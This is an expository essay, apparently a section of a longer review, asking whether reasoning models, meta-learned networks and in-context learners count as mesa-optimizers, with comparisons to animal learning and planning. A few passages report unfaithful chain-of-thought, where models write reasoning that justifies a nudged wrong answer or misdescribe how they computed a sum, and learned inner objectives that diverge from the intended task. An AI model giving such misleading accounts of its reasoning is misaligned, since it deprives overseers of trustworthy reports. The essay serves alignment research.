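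Rewarding a model only for correct answers can strengthen self-correction. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem. It succeeds without a mistake in 30 and makes an error in the other 70. In 10 of those 70, it writes "wait" and rechecks its work, and 6 of those 10 succeed. The success rate is 60% for attempts with a recheck and 36% overall, so training makes rechecking more likely. The next batch contains more rechecks, and the process repeats.

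The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its 2025 reasoning model R1, this way. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping to a required format. During training, the model's reasoning became longer, and it began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. Pretraining had probably supplied the phrases for this, since people write "wait" when they catch a mistake, and reinforcement learning made the model use them more often.

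Written reasoning counts as search only if the model proposes rival candidates and compares them. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) analyzed 44,662 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and grouped the phrases that open sentences into seven types of move, such as hypothesizing, drawing an inference and backtracking. Hypothesizing often came just before an inference, as it would if a model proposed an idea and then tested it. But when another language model judged 1,294 cases of backtracking on difficult science questions, it classed 85.4% as rechecking a single calculation or claim, 12.8% as reopening one part of the problem, and only 1.6% as abandoning the current strategy.

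These figures are percentages of events, not of chains of thought, so at a rate of 1.6%, a chain with 60 backtracks would still contain about one change of strategy. A search can also compare alternatives without changing the whole strategy, and reopening one part of a problem resembles a step back up a search tree. Still, the word "wait" alone is poor evidence of search, because most of the rechecks in this sample tested a step without considering another route. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) describes a similar range, from small checks to cases where the model abandons its approach after a contradiction.

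*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test. It gave models life-and-death problems from Go, in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. A move is correct only if it survives the opponent's best reply, so a solver who doesn't already know the answer has to consider alternatives. The researchers used a language model to turn each chain of thought into a tree of the moves considered. On a sample of 300 problems, these trees agreed with human experts' judgment in 93% to 98% of cases.

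The trees do branch, but they are small and inefficient. On easy problems without a list of options, the open model Kimi-K2.5 wrote about 31,000 tokens per problem. Its trees had about 25 nodes on average and reached a depth of about five moves, so each node took more than 1,000 tokens. It chose the right first move in 27.8% of these problems and in 4.4% of hard ones. When given four options, it scored 52.0% on easy problems and 34.0% on hard ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on easy problems with four options, scoring 80.0%, but got only 19.0% of hard problems without options.

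Bai and colleagues also scored how well each model directed its search, based mainly on how much of its tree followed wrong first moves and how soon it considered the right one. They compared the models with a plain tree search and with KataGo, a program that uses a neural network to guide its search. Most models scored much closer to the plain search than to KataGo. The stronger models did better mainly because they proposed the right move earlier and kept working on it, so learned judgment seems to contribute a lot to their success, as it does in Leela. For proprietary models, the researchers often had only summaries of the reasoning, which made those trees less complete. Newer models may also search better.

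### Do the written steps produce the answer?

If a model has effectively settled on an answer before it begins to write, its chain of thought could show a search that had no influence on that answer. Maar and colleagues cite studies in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified it. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post about its work on Claude, compared this with how Claude writes rhymes. In one mathematical example, Claude apparently chose the final number first and then wrote steps that led to it, much as it chose a rhyme and then wrote a line toward it. On that view, unfaithful reasoning is a case of backward planning.

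A model's written explanation can also misdescribe the method it used. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, another determined that it ends in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Unlike this explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it.

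The written steps probably matter more the harder a problem is to solve in a single pass. Claude can add two-digit numbers in one pass, so it doesn't need the text. In the star-shaped graphs of Xu and colleagues, models could trace only a few steps internally but solved 20-step problems when they wrote the trace out. The models must have relied on the written steps there, because they could not solve those problems without them. Search in text is therefore most likely to be real, and is most useful, on problems that are too deep for one pass.

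### Programs that search with a model

Developers also put search in ordinary code around the model. The simplest form is to sample many answers and keep one that passes a check. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and the checker never makes a mistake, a program that samples 20 independent attempts will return a correct answer 88% of the time. The model itself is no better at the task, since the improvement comes from discarding failures.

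In a tree search over drafts, the program checks partial answers. The default method in *LogicTrack* (2026) scores each step of the model's reasoning and accepts it if the score is at least 0.8. Otherwise it has the model rewrite the step, up to twice, and if every attempt fails it continues with the best one. One variant develops several partial chains in parallel, and another uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. In all three methods, code written by the researchers decides which draft to keep.

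AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves programs. A language model proposes changes to existing code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the system uses the better ones as starting points for further changes. People write the evaluator for each problem. In a coding agent, by contrast, the model edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and decides what to try next. The surrounding code mostly carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

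| Arrangement | Source of the candidates | Source of the score | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | the model | the model | the model |
| Sampling with a checker | the model | tests, a proof checker or another model | a fixed program |
| Tree search over drafts | the model | a verifier or the model itself | a fixed program |
| AlphaEvolve | the model | an evaluator that people wrote | a fixed evolutionary procedure |
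| Coding agent | the model | tests and error messages, which the model interprets | mostly the model |

A language model that reasons in writing fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer when it compares alternatives and the comparison affects its answer. Its trained weights supply the candidates, the judgments and the decision to stop. The search can be called internal even though anyone can read the text, because the model also reads it, and the text works as memory from one forward pass to the next, much as the Sokoban network's internal state does. The search criterion is harder to locate. If the task is to find a number whose square is 81, the model can test each candidate against that condition, but the condition came from the prompt and will be different in the next prompt.

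When a program samples a model's outputs, checks them and selects among them, the whole system is an optimizer, but this does not make the model a mesa-optimizer. As in a traditional chess program, programmers wrote the search, and anyone can read its criterion in the code. The model may only be suggesting likely answers. A coding agent is an intermediate case, since the tests come from outside the model but the model decides how to respond when one fails. If its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on such tasks, much of the search is learned.

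For some mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that themselves search for good solutions when they run. One search thus selects another, as in mesa-optimization, but the selected search is readable code with an objective that people supplied.

Training can also turn a hand-written search into a learned one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on written records of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. The models then produced searches of this kind in their own text, with no program directing them. They improved when the researchers left out the last step of each recorded search, which suggests that the models could do that step within a forward pass. Training on records of other search strategies worked no better, and the researchers warn that models that can backtrack may produce long but ineffective reasoning.

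## Is a network that has learned how to learn a mesa-optimizer?

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and some game-playing networks improve over several attempts at a new game. Their weights stay fixed throughout, so training must have built a learning procedure into the network. If that procedure lowers an error or raises a reward, it seems to be an optimizer that another optimizer produced.

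### Two loops

Meta-learning has two nested loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent slowly adjusts the weights across many tasks. In the inner loop, the network works on one task with its weights frozen and stores what it learns about the task in its activations. The outer loop optimizes performance over the whole inner loop, so it favors weights that make the network learn quickly.

In November 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. Both groups trained recurrent networks that received their own last action and the resulting reward at each step. Duan's group preserved the network's internal state across a series of episodes in one environment and reset it before the next environment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey,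 notes that this setup doesn't explicitly require the network to explore. Training reinforces exploration only because it raises the total reward over the series.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems, in which each arm pays 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0. They compared the network with strategies designed by people. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index scores each arm, including the value of learning more about it, and is in theory optimal for bandits without a fixed end. The table shows average total reward.

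| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell behind on the largest problem. When the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the choices of the Gittins strategy, it matched that strategy's performance. The architecture could therefore implement a better learning strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found. The imitation result is also an example of amortization, because the network learned to map a record of pulls directly to a good choice.

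Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits and tested it on 300 new ones with the learning rate set to zero. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB1 but worse than the Gittins index. Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance, so its improvement within each bandit depended on the rewards it observed there.

In another of their experiments, the learned procedure gave up reward to gain information. Each episode had 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but its payoff showed which arm was the good one. Trying the first ten arms in turn until the good one turns up earns 11 points on average. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the good arm four times, as the trained network did, earns about 20.6. Thompson sampling and UCB1 could not use the clue. But the eleventh arm had the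 same role in every episode, so a fixed habit of pulling it first would have been enough to get the clue.

The inner learner can also be a different kind of algorithm from the one that trained it. In a task from neuroscience, choosing A or B led to one of two places. A led to the first place 75% of the time, and B led to the second equally often. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which place was better varied between episodes. Suppose the network chooses B, unexpectedly ends up in the first place and gets a reward. A model-free learner that repeats rewarded actions will choose B again, whereas one that uses knowledge of the connections will switch to A. Wang's network switched to A, although a model-free algorithm had trained it.

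Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as planning with an internal model, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged other interpretations. The task's connections were the same in every episode, so training could have stored the rule "switch after an unlikely win" in the weights. That rule gives the right choice without look-ahead.

### Matching the ideal learner

An ideal learner starts from how common each kind of task is, updates those odds with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and then acts to get the best expected result. This can take very little machinery. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the ideal prediction for heads is

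$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

After heads, tails, heads, it is 3/5. The learner has to remember only two counts.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the ideal solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learners. To compare how the two worked internally, the researchers trained a small network to translate one learner's internal states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs.

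Translating the trained networks' states into the ideal learner's worked very well. Translating in the opposite direction was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the networks kept unnecessary detail. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states, although the ideal learner needs only the counts. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' states translated well, perhaps because a random recurrent network already keeps a record of its inputs. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

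The ideal coin predictor only counts and divides, so a network can behave optimally without optimizing while it runs. Mikulik and colleagues caution that more complex tasks may have ideal solutions that the network can't represent or that training doesn't reach.

### Learning a new game in minutes

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the method on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The paper describes AdA, an agent that sees a simulated three-dimensional world from a first-person view. Its inputs include a description of its goal, and it gets a reward only when it meets that goal. Each task has its own rules, which may be partly hidden. For example, one rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when they come close together. The world allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

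AdA's attempts at a task lasted 10 to 40 seconds each. During training, it made up to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. An automatic curriculum picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, and its score on more than 80% of them improved when it had more attempts.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 new, hand-designed tasks. Both improved at similar rates with more attempts, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The people solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. AdA solved others that the people could not, probably because those tasks required precise control.

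Networks with attention learned to adapt, but a plain recurrent network did not. Selecting tasks at random worked much worse than using the curriculum. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion helped, especially for the larger of two models, which fits the earlier evidence that variety favors general methods.

On a typical task, AdA tried different combinations of objects until one worked, and in later attempts it went more directly to the right objects. The team calls this "hypothesis-driven exploration". They based that description on the agent's movements, which can't show whether AdA compared possible actions internally before trying one.

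### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Researchers have examined the inner learner more directly in transformers that learn from examples in their input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent.

Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and asks for the value at x = 4. Both examples lie on the line y = 3x, so the answer is 12. An ordinary learner could start with the model y = wx and w = 0, then change w by gradient descent on the squared error:

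$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

N is the number of examples and η is the step size. With η = 0.2, the first step changes w by 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction for x = 4 is 6.

An attention layer can get the same 6 without computing w explicitly. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 4 and 8, then multiplies these scores by the examples' targets, 3 and 6, which gives 12 and 48. It adds the results and multiplies the sum by 0.1, a constant that training can store in the weights. The layer also subtracts the new slope's prediction from each example's target. This leaves 1.5 and 3, and the next layer repeats the calculation on those remainders.

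| Layer | Unexplained targets at the start | Added to the prediction | Prediction for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

Each layer performs one step, and the predictions approach 12. The construction omits softmax, which standard attention uses to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The researchers then checked whether training finds these weights. They trained one-layer networks on random regression problems with ten-dimensional inputs and never repeated a problem. The networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of a single gradient step at the best step size. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones didn't change the loss. On inputs outside the training range, the networks and gradient descent got worse in the same way. Deeper networks did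 better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but a variant that also transforms the inputs matched them closely. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gives theoretical support for such variants. Gradient descent matched networks with softmax less well, and von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

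In these experiments, the training objective directly rewarded learning from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each item was multiplied by a hidden matrix, with some noise added, to produce the next. Every sequence had a new matrix, so a network couldn't succeed by memorizing matrices.

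The first layer learned to pair each item with the one before it, in effect turning the sequence into a set of training examples. Later layers fitted a model to those examples. In one-layer networks without softmax, the learned calculation was almost exactly one gradient step. In six-layer networks of this kind, the weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace 3,200 in each attention head. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Their errors fell as sequences got longer, much as errors fell when a matching number of optimization steps was used, and probes showed that the prediction improved from layer to layer. The paper calls the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer because it came from training and nobody had built it in.

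### Do language models learn this way?

Some transformer weights may carry out gradient descent on a given task. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that evidence for this offers little support for the further claim that ordinary pretraining on text leads to such weights, so that in-context learning in language models is gradient descent.

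The first criticisms concerned the constructed weights. For the language model LLaMA, the 2022 construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in two kinds of weight matrix to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also needs a constant that depends on the number of examples. In the regression example, the 0.1 is the step size divided by the number of examples, which is two, so with four examples it would have to be 0.05. During the training of another model, GPT-J, the weights kept changing while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, which doesn't fit a theory that depends on one specific set of weights.

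Shen and colleagues also pointed out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up the errors, while a language model's answer depends on the order of the examples in its prompt. They also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that learning from the prompt and gradient descent changed its output probabilities in different ways.

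The order argument rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but some layers could still do something similar as part of a larger computation. The 2023 experiments partly address the complaint about training objectives, since those transformers were trained to predict the next item. But their data came from simple mathematical systems, and von Oswald and colleagues say more work is needed outside such controlled settings.

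The question is still open. *Learning without training* (2025) calls it a central issue whether language models learn new tasks from the prompt or mainly use the examples to select abilities they already have. One piece of evidence for the second view is that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones often reduces performance only slightly.

Another family of theories treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the examples raise or lower the probability of different tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models in-context learning as inference over hidden concepts. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer's predictions became nearly identical to an ideal Bayesian predictor's after three or four examples. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points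 out that these results hold under specific assumptions and don't prove that a language model performs Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts.

*Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent and Bayesian inference as separate theoretical accounts, but both can be true. The Bayesian account mainly describes which answer the network should reach, and gradient descent is one way to reach it. For the sequences in the 2023 experiments, the error that the network minimizes is lowest at the Bayesian answer. A network can also reach good answers in other ways, such as through the counting circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced.

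### Building the inner loop in

If trained transformers approximate a fitting procedure layer by layer, designers can replace many layers with one that performs it exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues did this with their mesa-layer. At each position, it finds the linear model that best fits all the examples so far, with a small penalty on large weights. In the regression example, a penalty of 0.1 gives

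$$w=\frac{1\times 3+2\times 6}{1^2+2^2+0.1}\approx 2.94$$

The layer predicts about 11.8 in one step, whereas three gradient steps had reached only 10.5. A two-layer network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed much deeper standard transformers on the synthetic tasks. Its main drawback was having to process the sequence one position at a time during training. MesaNet, a later architecture published at ICLR 2026, uses a faster solver that handles blocks of positions in parallel, and its developers tested it on language.

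In a test-time training layer, the memory is itself a small model, and each new token triggers a training step on it while the rest of the network stays fixed. Nested Learning, a proposal from Google researchers, treats a whole architecture as a set of optimization problems inside one another, with parts that update at different speeds.

In these designs, people choose the inner optimization procedure, so its presence doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one. But outer training still determines much of what the inner loop does. In the mesa-layer, the designers fixed squared error as the criterion, but the network learns during training how to turn the text into the inputs and targets of the fitting problem.

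Learned update rules such as Celo2, which change another network's weights, are trained to optimize. Their designers specify that task and leave the procedure to training. DeepMind instead trained AdA to meet goals in a simulated world, so any optimization inside it would be a by-product.

### Does it count?

There is a strong case that a transformer that performs gradient descent on its context is a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer when it trains a network, so it would be odd to exclude the same procedure when it runs inside one. The network moves through a space of possible models. In the example, the model's slope goes from 1.5 to 2.25 to 2.625, and the squared error falls each time. The network doesn't calculate the squared error itself, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't need to either, because it uses only the gradient.

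The inner criterion can even differ from the task's. Von Oswald and colleagues gave one of their sequence-trained transformers a regression problem in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The network had learned to treat every item as the answer to the item before it, so it fitted the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂) as well as the useful pair (x₁, y₁), and its error rose briefly before it fell. The procedure had become good at solving a slightly wrong problem, like an agent that has learned to walk to red objects instead of doors.

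There are also good reasons not to call such a network a mesa-optimizer. A single layer in the regression example computes a weighted sum of the targets, which we can describe completely without mentioning optimization. The calculation also takes a fixed number of steps and improves one model without comparing alternatives, so it wouldn't meet the definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024.

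The more important difference is that the procedure adjusts a model to fit data that have already arrived, rather than selecting anything for its effects in the world. Even if a network could make the next item easier to predict by influencing whoever writes it, fitting a line to past examples wouldn't lead it to do so. The 2019 paper's concern about learned objectives applies mainly to systems that choose actions for their consequences.

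Meta-reinforcement learning agents such as AdA and the bandit players act to bring about outcomes, and they often try several options, observe the results and keep the best one. This resembles search, except that the scores come from the environment. A system that scores options internally can avoid a bad action it has never tried, whereas a trial-and-error learner may have to take it once. The experiments on bandits and AdA don't establish that the networks score untried options internally, because stored habits and simple counts could explain much of the behavior.

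A network that has learned how to learn can therefore be a mesa-optimizer, but learning within a run is not enough to make it one. Transformers trained on synthetic data are good evidence of optimization, but that optimization has no goal in the world. The adaptive agents do pursue goals, but nobody has yet traced in detail how they do it. The Sokoban network is a better example of optimization and goal pursuit together.

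## What does animal evolution show about when planning pays?

Natural selection is the best-known case of one search process producing another. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a base optimizer whose objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. They say that plants and most other organisms only follow heuristics that selection has tuned, while humans also search for ways to reach their goals and so can do things that selection never prepared them for, such as building computers. They explain the difference by task variety, arguing that selection has to prepare plants for so many conditions that their policies must stay simple.

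According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, evolution is more complicated than this, and the comparison is an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Humans show that selection can produce planners, but selection also produced plants, so the existence of humans is weak evidence about which conditions favor planning.

Biologists who study those conditions need different evidence for fixed responses, learning and planning. A fixed response appears in animals that have had no chance to learn it, like the burrowing of the foster-raised deer mice. Learning shows up as a difference between animals with different experience. An animal that plans predicts what its options would lead to and chooses among them, so it can choose well without having tried them. Evidence of planning therefore has to rule out inborn responses and past rewards as explanations. Of the three, only planning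 corresponds to the internal search of a mesa-optimizer.

### The wasp in the loop

The standard example of a fixed response is the behavior of the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyzes a cricket as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside, then comes out and drags it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the best-known version, she did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the example famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines.

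Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story back to the French entomologist Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre also found that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, but he set them aside as exceptions. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and she broke the routine after four, four and seven repeats. The modern story probably comes from a popular science book that mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but later writers left it out.

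Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test in 1985, moving the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the nest visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Repeating the visit may also be useful. Brockmann thought it prevents prey from getting stuck in the nest, and Walter Teschner found that some wasps of a related genus go inside to turn around.

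Digger wasps can be flexible in other tasks. Gerard Baerends found that females of another species look after several nests at once. A female inspects each nest and then, sometimes a day later, brings a number of caterpillars suited to the size of the larva and the food that remains. Keijzer concludes that wasp behavior is neither completely fixed nor completely variable. An animal can repeat itself pointlessly in one test and still adapt well in others, so a single failure is weak evidence about its general abilities. Flexibility doesn't demonstrate planning either, because a wasp could follow a simple rule that links what she finds in a nest to how many caterpillars she brings.

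### When learning pays

In a 1991 model, the behavioral ecologist David Stephens found that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within a generation, as Bergman and Feldman (1994) summarize in *On the Evolution of Learning*. Learning is useless if the world changes so fast that experience is out of date at once.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a fly eats ten meals in its life and chooses each time between foods A and B, only one of which is nutritious. One fly is born preferring A and always eats it. Another tries A first, learns from that meal which food is nutritious, and eats that food for the other nine meals.

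| Chance that A is the good food | When the good food can change | Good meals with a fixed preference | Good meals with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | between generations | 5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | at every meal | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | between generations | 9 | 9.9 |
| 90% | at every meal | 9 | 8.3 |
| 100% | never | 10 | 10 |

In the fourth row, learning does harm because the learner sometimes switches to B after one unlucky meal, although A is still the better choice. If the ability to learn also uses up the equivalent of one good meal, learning gives a fly a net benefit only in the first row.

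In theory, whether learning evolves depends on how often the same action is best across generations and how reliably experience predicts what is best later in life. Dunlap and Stephens (2009) pointed out in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that biologists knew a lot about how learning works but had few hard facts about how it evolves. Fruit flies are useful for studying this because their generations are short and experimenters can decide which choices lead to offspring. Dunlap-Lehtilä's thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), describes a 30-generation experiment that varied both change across generations and the reliability of experience. The interaction between the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as the theory predicts.

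*Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) reports a second experiment, which varied how reliable smells and colors were as cues for populations of flies over 40 generations. Flies from populations with reliable smells learned more readily about smells than about colors, and reliable colors had the opposite effect. Selection had shaped what the flies learned easily, so even a flexible animal inherits assumptions about which cues matter.

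Learning has drawbacks besides early mistakes. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that fruit fly populations bred for better learning had shorter lives, and that populations bred for long life learned less well. In cabbage white butterflies, better learners have fewer eggs. The size of these trade-offs is uncertain, and later work on fast associative learning reports only modest ones. *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016) adds that predictions should include opportunity costs, meaning what an animal gives up while it learns.

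Flies do use learning under more natural conditions. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, flies in a greenhouse were more attracted to the smell of apple after eating palatable apple-flavored food and unpalatable orange-flavored food than after the reverse. But Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) say in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that few studies so far have directly tested the evolution of learning. They also note that modelers define change in widely different ways, so a result that supports one model may not support another.

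### A prey animal that looks ahead

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, asked when planning is better than habit. Vertebrates began to move onto land around 380 million years ago, and the distance they could see increased about a hundredfold. A fish that notices a predator often has about a second to react, while a land animal may have time to plan. Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal trying to reach safety on a 15-by-15 grid. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey, and it chased the prey 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

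The planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search to simulate its own moves and the predator's replies. It explored up to 5,000 states before each move, enough to cover every option about six moves ahead, though safety was at least 14 moves away. The habitual prey picked a complete route from those that had previously led the planner to safety and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. If a route succeeded, the prey was more likely to choose it in later trials.

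On an open grid, the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Survival rose with visual range, and so did the benefit of simulating more states. But habit did about as well as planning at every range, because nearly all successful routes ran along the edges of the grid, and prey could follow them without watching the predator.

The researchers then generated 200 grids with obstacles that blocked the view. They measured clutter by entropy, which is 0 for an empty grid and 1 when half the squares are blocked. Planning clearly beat habit only for entropy between 0.4 and 0.6, or obstacles on roughly 8% to 15% of the squares. The edge routes still worked on emptier grids, and more cluttered grids had so few routes that habit could cover them. In between, the best route depended on where the predator went, and the planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away. When the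 researchers limited the prey's view to five squares or fewer on such grids, planning did no better than habit did with a full view.

Another simulated animal planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected parts of the grid and followed habits elsewhere. On grids where these parts formed distinct clusters, its survival rate was not significantly different from that of an animal that planned at every step.

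The main weakness of the comparison is that it treats habit as following a fixed route. An animal that does this can't react to the predator at all, but a learned rule could link each position of the predator to a good move without any look-ahead. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues does something like this, but Mugan and MacIver didn't test an animal with such a rule. The simulations show that the best move depends on the predator's position in partly cluttered places, but not that an animal has to plan to find it. The planner also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, which waited while the prey was thinking.

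These grids are only indirect evidence about evolution. Mugan and MacIver matched them to real habitats by how unevenly the gaps between obstacles are distributed, and the grids that favored planning resembled savannas, with patches of open and closed ground. They see this as a possible link between life on land and the evolution of planning. Reptiles complicate this link, since many live on land and see well but have shown less evidence of planning than mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also require a large brain and the faster neural computation that comes with warm blood, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps an animal looks ahead.

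### Rats at a junction, birds with a future

Some of the best evidence for planning in animals comes from recordings of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many of its cells fire when a rat is in a particular place, so researchers can use their activity to estimate which place the brain is representing. Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded these cells as rats ran through a maze with several T-shaped junctions. When a rat paused at a difficult choice, the represented place moved ahead of the animal, into the corridors it could take. Rats often look back and forth at such junctions, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error.

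These sequences show that the rat represents possible futures, as the probes showed for the Sokoban networks. They don't by themselves show that the rat scores each corridor and acts on the comparison. Current theories attribute the scoring and choice to interactions between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, whose activity becomes more synchronized when a rat moves from an enclosed corridor into an exposed one. Rats also shift from planning to habit once a task becomes familiar and stable, so the same animal may plan at first and follow a stored response a week later.

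Claims about planning in birds rest mainly on behavior. Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and their colleagues kept western scrub-jays in one of two rooms on alternate mornings and gave them breakfast in only one. When the jays later had an unexpected chance to store pine nuts in the evening, they put more in the room where they had gone hungry. A simpler explanation is that they stored food there because they had learned to associate that room with hunger. In a second experiment, the jays got a different kind of breakfast in each room, and they stored in each room the food it usually lacked. A general tendency to spread each kind of food over several places would produce the same pattern.

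Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to use a stone to open a box that contained food. The ravens later picked the stone from a tray of objects, although the box was absent and came back only after a delay. Critics replied that the stone had already led to food many times, so the birds may simply have learned to value it. Johan Lind supported this explanation by simulating a learner that attached value to objects that had preceded food but did not look ahead. It did about as well as the ravens. Ravens may still plan, but their success in this experiment can't settle whether they do.

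### What carries over to trained networks

Stephens's condition concerns the problem an animal faces rather than its biology, and it applies well to trained networks. The bandit networks of Lange and Sprekeler followed much the same rule. The predator simulations suggest that, similarly, planning pays only when the best action depends on details that training can't anticipate and the agent can observe those details in time to act on them.

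Animals may also offer a hint about how planning can develop in small steps. Fish appear to have mental maps of their surroundings, but there is little evidence that they plan with them. If such maps first served other purposes, selection could have added look-ahead to maps that were already useful. Training might do the same in a network that already predicts the results of moves.

Other pressures on animals have no close counterpart in training. For example, the genome's small size favors animals that learn and plan, but gradient descent doesn't put this pressure on networks.

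Energy use is another difference between evolution and training. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an animal that stops to think may also lose time or get caught. Planning helps an animal only when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, which may be why animals turn familiar routes into habits. Ordinary training doesn't penalize search within a forward pass for using energy, because a standard transformer performs the same amount of computation whether it compares plans or applies heuristics. The Sokoban agents are closer to animals in this respect, because every extra step they took to think lowered their score.

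Natural selection also acts on an animal's reproduction over its whole life. *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, 2019) examines how evolution and individual development divide the work of solving problems that involve a series of decisions. Selection can favor a clumsy youth if what the animal learns then leads to more offspring later. But an animal's number of offspring doesn't show which of its thousands of decisions were good, so selection has little information for tuning them one by one. Pretraining gives a language model a separate correction for every token, which makes individual responses much easier to tune and weakens the pressure for a general method. Reinforcement learning with one reward at the end of a long episode is more like selection, and so is meta-learning over a series of attempts.

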